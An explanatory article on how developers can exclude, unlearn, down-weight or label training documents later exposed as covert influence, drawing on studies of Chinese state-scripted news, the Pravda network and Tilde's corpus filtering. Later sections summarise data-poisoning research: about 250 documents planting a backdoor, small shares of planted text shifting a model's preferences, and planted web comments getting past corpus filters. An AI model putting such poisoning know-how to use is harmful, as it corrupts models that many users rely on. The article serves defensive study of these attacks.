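# Labeling or Deleting Training Documents Later Exposed as Covert Influence

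## What can be done when a training document turns out to be covert influence

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from a training corpus, a collection of texts that its developer gathers largely from the public web. Some governments, companies and political groups publish there without disclosing it. Journalists, courts and researchers sometimes expose such a text, for example by showing that a foreign state was behind a "think tank" article or that a company was behind a scientific review defending its product. By then a model may already have learned from it. The developer has to decide whether to delete the document, label it or leave it alone, and the archives and journals that hold copies face a similar decision.

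### What counts as covert influence

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or politics by people who conceal their identity or intentions. A covert influence document is therefore a text whose sponsor meant it to shape readers' views and hid its real origin or purpose from them. It is exposed when the hidden origin becomes known.

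A document can count as covert influence even if its text is accurate. In the campaign that OpenAI described, ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the "International Burke Institute", a self-described expert community with a street address in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One was a Cambridge University Press article by the political scientist Yunas Samad, which the site credited to another professor. The article was real scholarship, and the deception lay in who republished it and why. If a developer removed every copy of the text from the training data, Samad's original would be lost too, but removing only the institute's pages would keep it.

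Open advocacy also aims to persuade, but readers can discount a position paper that a lobby group has signed. Honest error misleads without a hidden sponsor. Openly state-run media have an interest but declare it, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, treats them as a separate category. The line between covert and overt influence can blur. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drew on both kinds of material and found that extra training on news scripted by the Chinese state made a model's answers more favorable to that state. It also points out that a model separates a statement from its source, much as a covert operation does. An article published under a state broadcaster's name can reappear as an answer that doesn't name the broadcaster.

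### Why nobody can simply lift a document out of the weights

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that a model is trained to predict the next word in a piece of text, such as "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first its guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training program slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the model that store what it has learned, to make the correct word a little more likely. The program repeats this over millions of sentences.

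A document therefore makes many small changes to numbers in the model that other documents have also changed, so an engineer can't look up a single entry for it and erase it. OpenAI says that its models keep no copies of their training texts. That fairly describes the model file, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that models can still reproduce some of their training data almost exactly.

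In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give several reasons why a document's effects on a model are hard to reverse. They knew of no efficient way to measure how much one training example had contributed to a large network's weights. Training uses examples in random order, and each adjustment starts from the weights that earlier ones produced. A document used early in training therefore affects every later adjustment, and subtracting only its own adjustment would leave those later effects in place. Many different sets of weights can also fit the same corpus about equally well, so comparing two models' weights does not reveal whether they were trained on the same texts.

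The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model from scratch without it. Researchers often call this the "gold standard", but it is often too expensive for today's largest models. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster variant, which is to split the data into parts, train a separate model on each part, save the weights at intervals, and retrain only the model whose part contained the unwanted example. This was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, where accuracy also dropped. Bogen and colleagues note that an existing model can't be converted to this design, so the developer has to choose it before training begins.

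### The archive, the corpus and the weights

An exposed document can matter in three places. A library, journal or web archive keeps an archive copy for readers and researchers. The training corpus holds the copy a model learns from, and the model's weights hold whatever it learned from that copy. Someone can delete or label the document in any one of these places without changing the other two.

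Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose public web archive is one of the largest sources of training text, only partly removes documents on request. In *Setting the Record Straight*, its executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes that the organization cannot edit its stored files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl filters the addresses out of later crawls and blocks access to them through its public search tools, but it leaves the old files unchanged. Press Gazette recounts a report in The Atlantic that articles from The New York Times were still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove them; Skrenta denies misleading publishers. That dispute is about copyright, but the same limits would apply to a request to remove propaganda. Even if Common Crawl deleted a document completely, the document would remain in any copies developers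 had already downloaded, and models already trained on it would not change.

Labels have the same problem. When a journal retracts a paper, it usually labels the paper with a retraction notice and keeps it on view. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers and asked whether the journals had retracted them. All the retractions predated October 2023, at least nine months before the end of the models' training data. Even so, the models wrongly classified most of the papers as not retracted: 82% for OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, 84% for Google's Gemma 3 and 88% for DeepSeek R1.

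The models may have learned of more retractions than they could connect to a title and abstract, as Thelwall allows. Three papers in the study's comparison set happened to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and when the models received the full texts, they recognized the retraction in eight of nine cases. This small result suggests that a label in the text given to a model helps it recognize a retraction, and that a notice elsewhere on the journal's website may never do so.

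Deleting a document from a model's weights leaves the archive copy accessible. Many assistants use retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and the model reads them before answering. A model that never trained on a planted article can still repeat it after finding it on the web.

### Four responses and two tests

Exclusion means that the developer removes the identified documents from the corpus and trains a model without them. Unlike the weights, the corpus can be searched like a database, so an engineer can find every page from a given web domain and drop it. But exclusion does not guarantee what the model will output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model that has trained on no copyrighted pictures of Spiderman and may still draw something very like him, because it generalizes from the remaining data. A planted claim will survive in the same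 way if honest writers also make it.

Machine unlearning changes the weights of an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on a forget set, the documents whose influence the developer wants to remove. The result is usually judged against a model trained without those documents. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that the term "unlearning" covers two aims. Untraining removes only the influence of the documents in the forget set, while unlearning in their stricter sense removes the whole pattern those documents exemplify. The distinction matters for an exposed campaign because investigators may have found only part of it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which untraining methods failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted data. Bogen and colleagues add that most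 methods described as unlearning for generative models achieve neither aim, because they make unwanted outputs less likely without establishing what remains in the weights.

Down-weighting keeps the document but reduces its effect. In training, the developer can shrink the adjustments it causes to the model. In retrieval, the search system can rank it lower.

A provenance label is any attached record of where a document came from and what investigators later found out about it. Some labels, such as a journal's notice or a column in a dataset, are available to people and filtering programs but are not part of the text the model trains on. A source tag is a provenance label inside that text, such as a web address or a special token at the top. It is meant to make the model associate the claim with its source instead of treating it as general opinion.

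Any of these responses is effective only if the model now behaves as it would have without the deception. Whether it seems to do so depends on how it is tested. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models favored the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of cases. When they instead answered a series of yes-or-no questions, from which a fixed rule picked a capital, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements. For some facts, the models answered the direct question correctly, but their yes-or-no answers still pushed the choice toward the false answer. Training on corrections also brought back the fact without repairing the decisions that depended on it. A developer who tests a treated model only with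 direct questions may therefore wrongly conclude that the treatment worked.

The other test is whether someone outside the company can verify what the developer did. Bourtoule and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as a certificate of removal, but their set-up assumes an honest provider. An outsider who sees neither the corpus nor the training run has only the company's word and the model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, could compare training texts with models' answers because they chose models with open corpora. On eight policy issues, the stances in the two had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. This does not prove that the texts caused the answers, but it supports the researchers' request that developers document what a corpus contains, so that others can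 trace a model's behavior to it.

### An example with 100 documents

Suppose a corpus holds 100 documents on some question. Seventy are ordinary, and 7 of those assert a claim, B. A hidden sponsor planted the other 30, all of which assert B. Suppose also that the learner reproduces the frequencies in its training data, so the share of its answers that assert B equals the share of documents that do.

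| What the developer does | Documents asserting B, out of those that count | Answers asserting B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37 of 100 | 37% |
| Excludes all 30 planted documents | 7 of 70 | 10% |
| Finds and excludes only 15 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| Counts all 30 at one fifth | 13 of 76 | 17% |
| Tags all 30, user asks without the tag | 7 of 70 | 10% |
| Tags only 15, user asks without the tag | 22 of 85 | 26% |

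Exclusion and tagging give identical results here because, when a question lacks the tag, the ideal learner answers from the untagged documents, which are the same ones exclusion would have left. Any planted document the developer misses remains among them either way. Perfect untraining of the same documents would also match these figures, because untraining is measured against exclusion.

The tagged model keeps a record of what the sponsor claimed, which exclusion discards. When prompted with the tag, it asserts B every time. Down-weighting falls in between, and in this example it is the weakest treatment if the developer has found all the covert documents. It does better if the exposure was a mistake and the 30 documents were honest. The correct figure would then be 37%, and down-weighting's 17% is closer to that than 10% is.

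Finding the covert documents matters more than choosing whether to tag or delete them. The first 15 that the developer finds lower the figure by 11 points, and the remaining 15 lower it by another 16. Deleting every document that asserts B, whoever wrote it, would also distort the result, because it would bring the figure to 0% and remove what seven honest authors wrote. Even the 10% only reflects how often ordinary writers assert B, and B may be true or false.

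Real models may not behave like this learner. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A learner that only repeated frequencies would give the correct version 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave it 59%, while smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, even the 86-million-weight model gave the correct version only about 49%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the texts. A coordinated campaign is more like the consistent rule than random error, which is a reason not to expect a model to discount it unaided. However, these were small models doing mathematics, and they did favor the correct answer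 over one false rule of a different design.

Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts, which falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over fires they were alleged to have lit deliberately, and 183 people had faced legal action of some kind. Tian and Rizoiu gave a model extra training in which the false posts made up 1.76% of the text. It then asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. The 1.76% is a share of all the extra text, not just the text about the fires, so it does not translate directly into the example above. The three training runs on the false posts differed only in their random seed, yet they produced the claim in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers,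 a wide spread for identical documents. The models also asserted the arrests in some answers that left out the inflated number, although the posts had stated the two together, so a check that looked only for the number would have missed those answers.

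## State-scripted news in Chinese-language training data

In a study published in Nature in May 2026, Waight and colleagues traced news scripted by the Chinese government into web text used for training, then tested how such text affects models' answers. They looked for state influence that was already in a training corpus, whereas the researchers in the bushfire experiment added the false posts themselves. The study is the best evidence so far that covert influence documents change models.

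### Finding the scripted articles

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the media, orders newspapers to print certain government-written articles. The papers adapt them lightly and run them alongside their own reporting, so a reader can't easily tell which stories the government required. Waight, Yuan and colleagues call this scripted propaganda in *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025).

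*Speaking with One Voice*, a summary by the Stanford research center SCCEI, explains how researchers identified state-scripted news in Chinese newspapers. They started from more than 1,000 leaked propaganda directives and linked the government's scripts to newspaper articles. They then searched for groups of similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers. Newspapers also share syndicated copy, such as weather and soccer reports, but it rarely appears in so many of them at once. The classification is a prediction, since the researchers don't have a leaked directive for every script.

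This method yielded 530,694 scripted articles from 2012 to 2022. Waight and colleagues added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The app's content is openly official, so only the newspaper articles count as covert influence documents here. Several results below combine the two sets, which the researchers together call state-coordinated media.

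### Matching them against a training corpus

Commercial developers don't disclose their corpora, so the researchers searched CulturaX, a public training corpus derived from Common Crawl that contains about 189 million Chinese-language documents. They split each text into overlapping five-word sequences and compared texts by cosine similarity, which is 0 when two texts share no sequences and 1 when their sequences are identical. They set the threshold for a match at 0.2, which is the score for two texts that each have 100 distinct sequences and share 20 of them. To check the threshold, two research assistants read sample pairs and judged whether one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third. Among pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%.

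About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was much higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%. It was highest for pages about plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

State-coordinated text is about 12 times as common in CulturaX as text from Chinese Wikipedia, which the researchers found in 0.13% of the dataset using the same five-word matching method. The ratio rises to about 41 if only documents from Wikipedia's own site are counted, but that overstates the difference because it excludes Wikipedia text copied to other sites while counting state text wherever it appears.

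Most matches are partial. Many web pages in CulturaX combine several pieces of content, only one of which overlaps with a state text. Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site, and the ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. The researchers think some matches come from newspapers that carried the scripts, but that more probably come from official phrasing that spread across the Chinese web. The 3.1 million is therefore not a count of covert influence documents, since some of these pages borrow from the openly official app and others may repeat standard official wording without any hidden sponsor. The search also missed texts, because the researchers captured only some of the state's direct interventions in the press.

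### Signs of the same text in commercial models

To test whether commercial models had trained on such material, Waight and colleagues selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether the models nearly reproduced the rest. The models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as for the other phrases.

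Because a model might guess the end of a slogan without having memorized it, the researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6.47% of the state phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. Reproducing a common phrase doesn't show which document a model learned it from, but the models also reproduced some three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripted articles. This is stronger evidence that they had trained on the articles themselves.

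### What extra training on the scripts did

The only experiment that changed the training text used Llama 2 13b, a 13-billion-weight model that Meta makes available for download. The model's original training included very little Chinese. The researchers further trained three versions, each on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One received scripted articles. Another received unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripts by broad topic, year and length. The third received general web pages of similar length from CulturaX, from which the researchers had removed text resembling state-coordinated media.

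All versions then received the same short training in following English instructions. The researchers asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to China than the answer of a base model given only the instruction training. The model retrained on just 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

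The other two sets of documents also made answers more favorable, but by less. The three versions differed only in their extra training text, so the scripts caused a larger shift than general Chinese text or other news from the controlled press did. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the base model and the version trained on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news called the system a hybrid, and the version trained on scripts called China "a democratic country".

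The answers differed less on whether local elections are fair. The base model already answered that they are fair "to a certain extent", and the version given extra training on web pages answered that they are fair and that China's electoral system is multi-party. That extra training did not include the identified state-coordinated documents, so excluding them would not necessarily prevent such an answer.

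The scripts also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean. These languages share some tokens, the units of text a model processes, with the simplified Chinese of the articles. Answers in English shifted too, though less. A developer who treats only the Chinese version of a product as exposed would therefore miss part of the effect.

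A repeat with Llama 3.1 gave the same overall result, but the effect was weaker when the instruction training was in Chinese. The scripts also came late in training, when examples tend to influence a model more. Most importantly for a developer, the experiment added scripts to a model that was weak in Chinese. Removing them from a corpus with many millions of other Chinese pages might change the model much less.

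### The audits of commercial models

If Chinese state text influences commercial models, the models should describe China more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same 70 questions about China in both languages. They translated the answers so that each pair appeared in one language, and nine research assistants chose the more favorable answer without knowing the original language of either. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions about other countries.

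In a larger audit, AI judges found the Chinese answer more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. The figures were higher for larger models from the same companies, at 88.2% for Claude Opus and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The researchers found the same tendency with questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

These audits show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason. Chinese-language writing could be more favorable to China even without state involvement, and search results can also differ by language. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false pro-China claims and found that they repeated more of the claims in Mandarin than in English. It attributed the gap to the information sources and systems behind the chatbots, which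 can include pages fetched when a question is asked.

Waight and colleagues compared 37 other countries to see whether the pattern extended beyond China. Each was home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so its own media probably supplied much of the training text in that language. The less press freedom a country had, the more models tended to favor its government when asked in its language instead of English. The pattern largely disappeared when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself, so a general difference in tone between languages is a less likely explanation. The result is still correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many other ways.

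### Older models and the later replication

The commercial models in the paper were old by the time it appeared. The researchers collected the GPT-3.5 answers for the human raters in November 2023, ran most of the other audits on China in 2024, and finished the memorization test and the comparison of countries in early 2025. They describe the tested models as "essentially retired" in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

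The researchers therefore repeated the memorization test, the Chinese-English audit and the comparison of countries on models current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Messing, one of the researchers, reports that every current model still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models tended to favor its government in the local language (correlation -0.89). DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favorable to China in both languages, so comparing only the two languages would understate its slant.

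Messing also reports much higher memorization rates in the newer models. Larger models tend to memorize more, but some of the increase may come from changes to the test. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page of the study's companion website, the researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment and allowed them longer answers than the older models.

Refusals make it harder to compare countries. The original audit counted them like any other answer, but the replication left out every question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit*, another page of the website, lists refusal rates of 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the results for these two models are based on rather different sets of questions.

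### What the case means for a developer's response

In Good Authority, the researchers point out that AI companies could have identified and excluded state-coordinated sources. Blocking known government and news domains would be simplest, but it would leave about 88% of the matched documents in CulturaX. Matching the text would catch more if the developer had a collection of scripts to match against. The existing collection depends on leaked directives and covers one country. Waight and colleagues also can't publish the full articles, because they don't own the copyright.

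Even with a complete collection, deleting the matched pages would also remove a lot of text that has nothing to do with the state, because many of those pages are composites. The matches are a small part of the Chinese corpus but make up nearly a quarter of the pages that mention party plenums, so a model trained without them would have noticeably less material on how China is governed.

The scripts also contain ordinary facts. SCCEI cites a 2012 article on heavy rainfall and the response to it. For most of the weeks before the Wuhan lockdown of January 23, 2020, the 708 newspapers in its sample together printed fewer than 50 articles a day about COVID-19, and nearly all of them were scripted. Later scripts included case counts, treatments and unemployment figures. Deleting the scripted articles would remove most of what those newspapers reported about the start of the pandemic, along with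 the evidence of how the government presented it.

A provenance label could keep those facts and record which passage matches a script, without marking the rest of the page. Labeling would still require the same identification work as deletion, and Waight and colleagues tested neither. They do warn that a company could hide the difference between languages by translating every question into English before its model answers, but that this would leave the scripts' influence in the weights.

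Censorship limits what deletion and labeling can achieve. The state also keeps critical reporting out of the press, and no treatment of published articles can supply the ones newspapers could not print.

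## The Pravda network: leaving known propaganda sites out of training

Most of the Chinese state text in CulturaX was on ordinary websites, where a developer could find it only by matching passages. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites, publishes under web addresses that researchers have listed, so a developer can drop its pages before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this for its model TildeOpen. TildeOpen's developers know of no earlier model filtered for state propaganda this way.

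### How researchers exposed the network

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, was the first to expose the network. *Portal Kombat* (2024), its report, describes at least 193 sites that published no original material and copied posts in bulk from pro-Russian Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and local official websites. Machine translation seems to have produced some of the foreign-language versions, one of which called the French foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, "The Column". Five sites aimed at Western countries published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023 but had few readers, averaging about 31,000 visits each that November.

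Much of the text came from openly Russian outlets such as the state news agency TASS, and the French-language site named its source at the bottom of each article. The sites' common operator was hidden, but VIGINUM inferred its existence from shared servers and page designs. According to CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), VIGINUM linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025.

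A year after the French report, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, suggested why the network publishes so much for so few readers. *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) identified 108 new domains and subdomains and concluded that the network appeared to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin text. The group calls this "LLM grooming". It inferred the purpose without evidence from the operator.

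The Decoder reports that in March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their responses, according to Meduza (2025), which also puts the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. The test could not show whether the claims came from training or from web search. CheckFirst notes that some researchers attribute the citations to a lack of credible information on niche topics and doubt that deliberate manipulation explains them.

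The network kept growing after the French report publicized it. EDMO (2024), a European group that monitors disinformation, found that the network had expanded significantly in the EU within weeks. By late October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 articles from 88 sites in 47 languages, and about 18,000 more were appearing each day.

### Pravda articles in Common Crawl

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline*, its April 2026 study, reports that the archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

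Each monthly crawl covers about 2 billion pages, so 40,000 articles would make up 0.002% of a single crawl even if they had all arrived in the same month. DFRLab still considers it almost certain that the articles will skew future models' answers on issues of interest to Russian foreign policy. They could make up a much larger share of the pages on those issues than of the whole crawl, as Chinese state text did on pages about party plenums, but DFRLab did not measure their share of any topic.

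DFRLab also tested whether a model had memorized propaganda. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to converse. The researchers gave it the first sentence of a January 2023 article in which RT, the Russian state broadcaster, repeated a false story about American-Ukrainian biolabs. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times in 2023.

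The same method found no trace of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages of its site Reliable Russian News in 2023. DFRLab concludes that a document's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model trained on it. Developers filter and deduplicate the archive before training. The model might also have trained on some of the pages without memorizing them well enough to repeat them. Counts of archived pages can also mislead because the pages may lack article text, as DFRLab found when it spot-checked those of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms.

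The audit could not establish whether any model had learned from Pravda articles. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its text, and DFRLab describes the model as roughly two generations behind the current frontier. The article Llama 3.1 reproduced came from an openly state-run outlet, so it was not a covert influence document. For Pravda, DFRLab's evidence shows only that the articles are in an archive that developers draw from, although DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised".

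### How Tilde filtered its corpus

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion weights for 34 European languages. The developers assembled its corpus from large public datasets and filtered out propaganda in two steps.

The developers first removed listed domains in every language. The lists covered Russian state outlets banned in the EU, the Pravda network and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. The developers still found strongly anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then used a statistical method to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by the words they tend to share, and deleted the clusters with keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT topics. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The final corpus still had 77.5 billion tokens of Russian, more than of any other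 human language except English, German, French and Polish.

Bergmanis and colleagues give a legal reason for the first step. Since March 2022 the EU has banned the broadcasting and distribution of content from several Russian state outlets, and the EU's General Court has upheld the ban. They call compliance an obligation, not an editorial choice. However, they cite no ruling that applies the ban to training data, and the sanctions CheckFirst describes were against Pravda's operator and its founder. A developer elsewhere could not assume that the law requires the same step.

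The second step was an editorial decision, which the developers defend at more length. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison and restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian-language web text on these subjects is therefore likely to reflect the state's view. The developers argue that writers in the corpus's other languages can express a range of views. In effect, they deleted much of the Russian-language web text about the war and left the model to learn about it from text in other languages.

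The topic filter ignores who wrote a document, so it also removes honest reporting. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) covers an investigation by Reporters Without Borders into chatbots that give users access to banned Russian outlets. The article also appeared in Russian, and a filter like Tilde's could easily delete that version because of its subject. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuances, such as those in online forum discussions.

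They did not measure the effect of the filtering. They ran no systematic tests for political bias, and they warn that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. They also did not train a second model on unfiltered text for comparison, because training at this scale costs too much. Without that comparison, even a good test result would not show that the filter was responsible.

TildeOpen's developers say they left out bias tests because most existing ones are in English and reflect American stereotypes, so translating them would not give a valid measure for Latvian or Estonian. This is a fair objection to tests of social stereotypes, but it applies less to propaganda, since NewsGuard had already tested chatbots with specific false stories from this network. TildeOpen is not trained to hold a conversation, but a tester could still compare the probabilities it assigns to true and false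 versions of the same sentence.

### When exclusion takes effect and what it misses

Excluding documents affects only models trained afterwards. Tilde filtered its corpus before training, so it needed no extra run. If it had learned of the propaganda later, it would have had to repeat a run that took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 80 days on the 768 processors it used. DFRLab argues that a full retrain is the only remedy once a model has learned harmful content, although researchers have also tried changing the weights with less computation. A company that regularly trains new models may prefer to wait for the next one, but people will keep using the old model in the meantime.

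A domain list can also include only the sites that investigators have already found. The five Western-facing Pravda sites were active by late June 2023, and VIGINUM published its findings in February 2024. A developer who collected a corpus between those dates had no public list. A developer who relied on VIGINUM's list a year later would have missed the domains that the American Sunlight Project had just found. Keeping a list current has become easier because CheckFirst now publishes free statistics for each site, updated at least twice a day, and sells access to the full archive of articles.

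The Pravda network only republishes, so removing its sites leaves the original stories, such as those from TASS, in the corpus unless the developer excludes those sources too. Other websites may also have picked up the claims. In March 2025, CheckFirst counted over 1,900 Wikipedia links to the network's sites in 44 languages. A filter that blocks the sites will not remove a Wikipedia sentence that relies on one of them.

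Planted documents that filters miss can have more influence in smaller languages. To make up for a shortage of Latvian text, Tilde repeated its Latvian data during training, using it about 2.3 times. Any planted Latvian document that the filters missed would have been repeated too, which is the opposite of down-weighting it.

### How much a small remainder can matter

Experiments suggest that small amounts of planted text can change a model. Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported effects from planted text that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the large general corpus used in the first stage of training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that such effects can persist through later fine-tuning and safety training. It also cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that about 250 documents,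 regardless of the size of the model or the corpus, could give a model a backdoor, which is an abnormal response to a particular trigger.

If a filter caught 99% of the 40,000 Pravda articles in Common Crawl, 400 would remain, which is more than the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor. But a developer can't use the 250 figure to estimate how many articles it would take to change a model's account of the war in Ukraine. A backdoor's trigger can be a phrase that hardly appears in ordinary text, so the planted documents face little competition, whereas a false article about Ukraine competes with a great deal of other reporting.

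Graf and colleagues tested something closer to persuasion. They pretrained models of five sizes on web text mixed with passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favoring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without the planted passages.

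| Model | Planted text at 0.1% of training text | Planted text at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights, after pretraining | 18.6 | 3.0 |
| 65 million weights, after instruction training | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 billion weights, after pretraining | 19.0 | 11.2 |
| 1.3 billion weights, after instruction training | 2.6 | 2.3 |

Reducing the share of planted text from 0.1% to 0.001% is equivalent to excluding 99% of it. This removed most of the effect in the smallest model, but more than half of the effect remained in the largest model after pretraining. A developer therefore can't assume that removing nearly all of a campaign's text removes nearly all of its influence.

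Instruction training then reduced the effect in the largest model to less than 3 points at either level, although it was not designed to counter the planted claims. That makes the result less alarming for finished chatbots. Even the largest model was small by commercial standards, and a model that prefers one prepared sentence to another may not show the same preference when it writes freely.

Graf and colleagues also studied comments that outsiders leave on web pages, which a domain list cannot catch. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page would reach a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the page's text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training corpus. Multiplying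 the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13%. By comparison, Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The 0.13% figure estimates how much of the crawl could carry planted comments into a corpus if someone posted them on every page with a comment section. It does not measure existing propaganda. The researchers posted nothing on live sites, and they note that some sites may block automated comments in ways their method can't detect. Other developers' filters could also give a different figure.

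Blocking the domain over such a comment would be a mistake, because it would also delete the honest publisher's article. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before training or filter them separately from the article. Developers could also flag or down-weight pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. The researchers did not test these measures.

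### Propaganda that chatbots find by searching

Excluding a site from training does not stop a chatbot from finding it through web search. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of their answers in Russian, 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's 2026 election, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9%.

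The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, so blocking the network alone would have left nearly all of them. NewsGuard's much higher figure of 33% isn't comparable, because NewsGuard asked about false stories that the network was already known to have spread. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues saw no increase before the election and mainly attribute the citations to how the assistants retrieve sources, not to coordinated interference. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. A label would have given readers that information without removing the source.

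In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, says a chatbot may draw on a hostile or sanctioned site if it clearly names the source, gives context and debunks the claim where appropriate. The study tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on "data voids", topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream media barely cover. It therefore shows how the models handle especially difficult questions, whereas the Latvian study found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics.

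Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. Of those answers, Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% and Claude in 28%. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Mistral answered yes and cited the Russian defense ministry without a caveat. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence to presenting the capture as fact.

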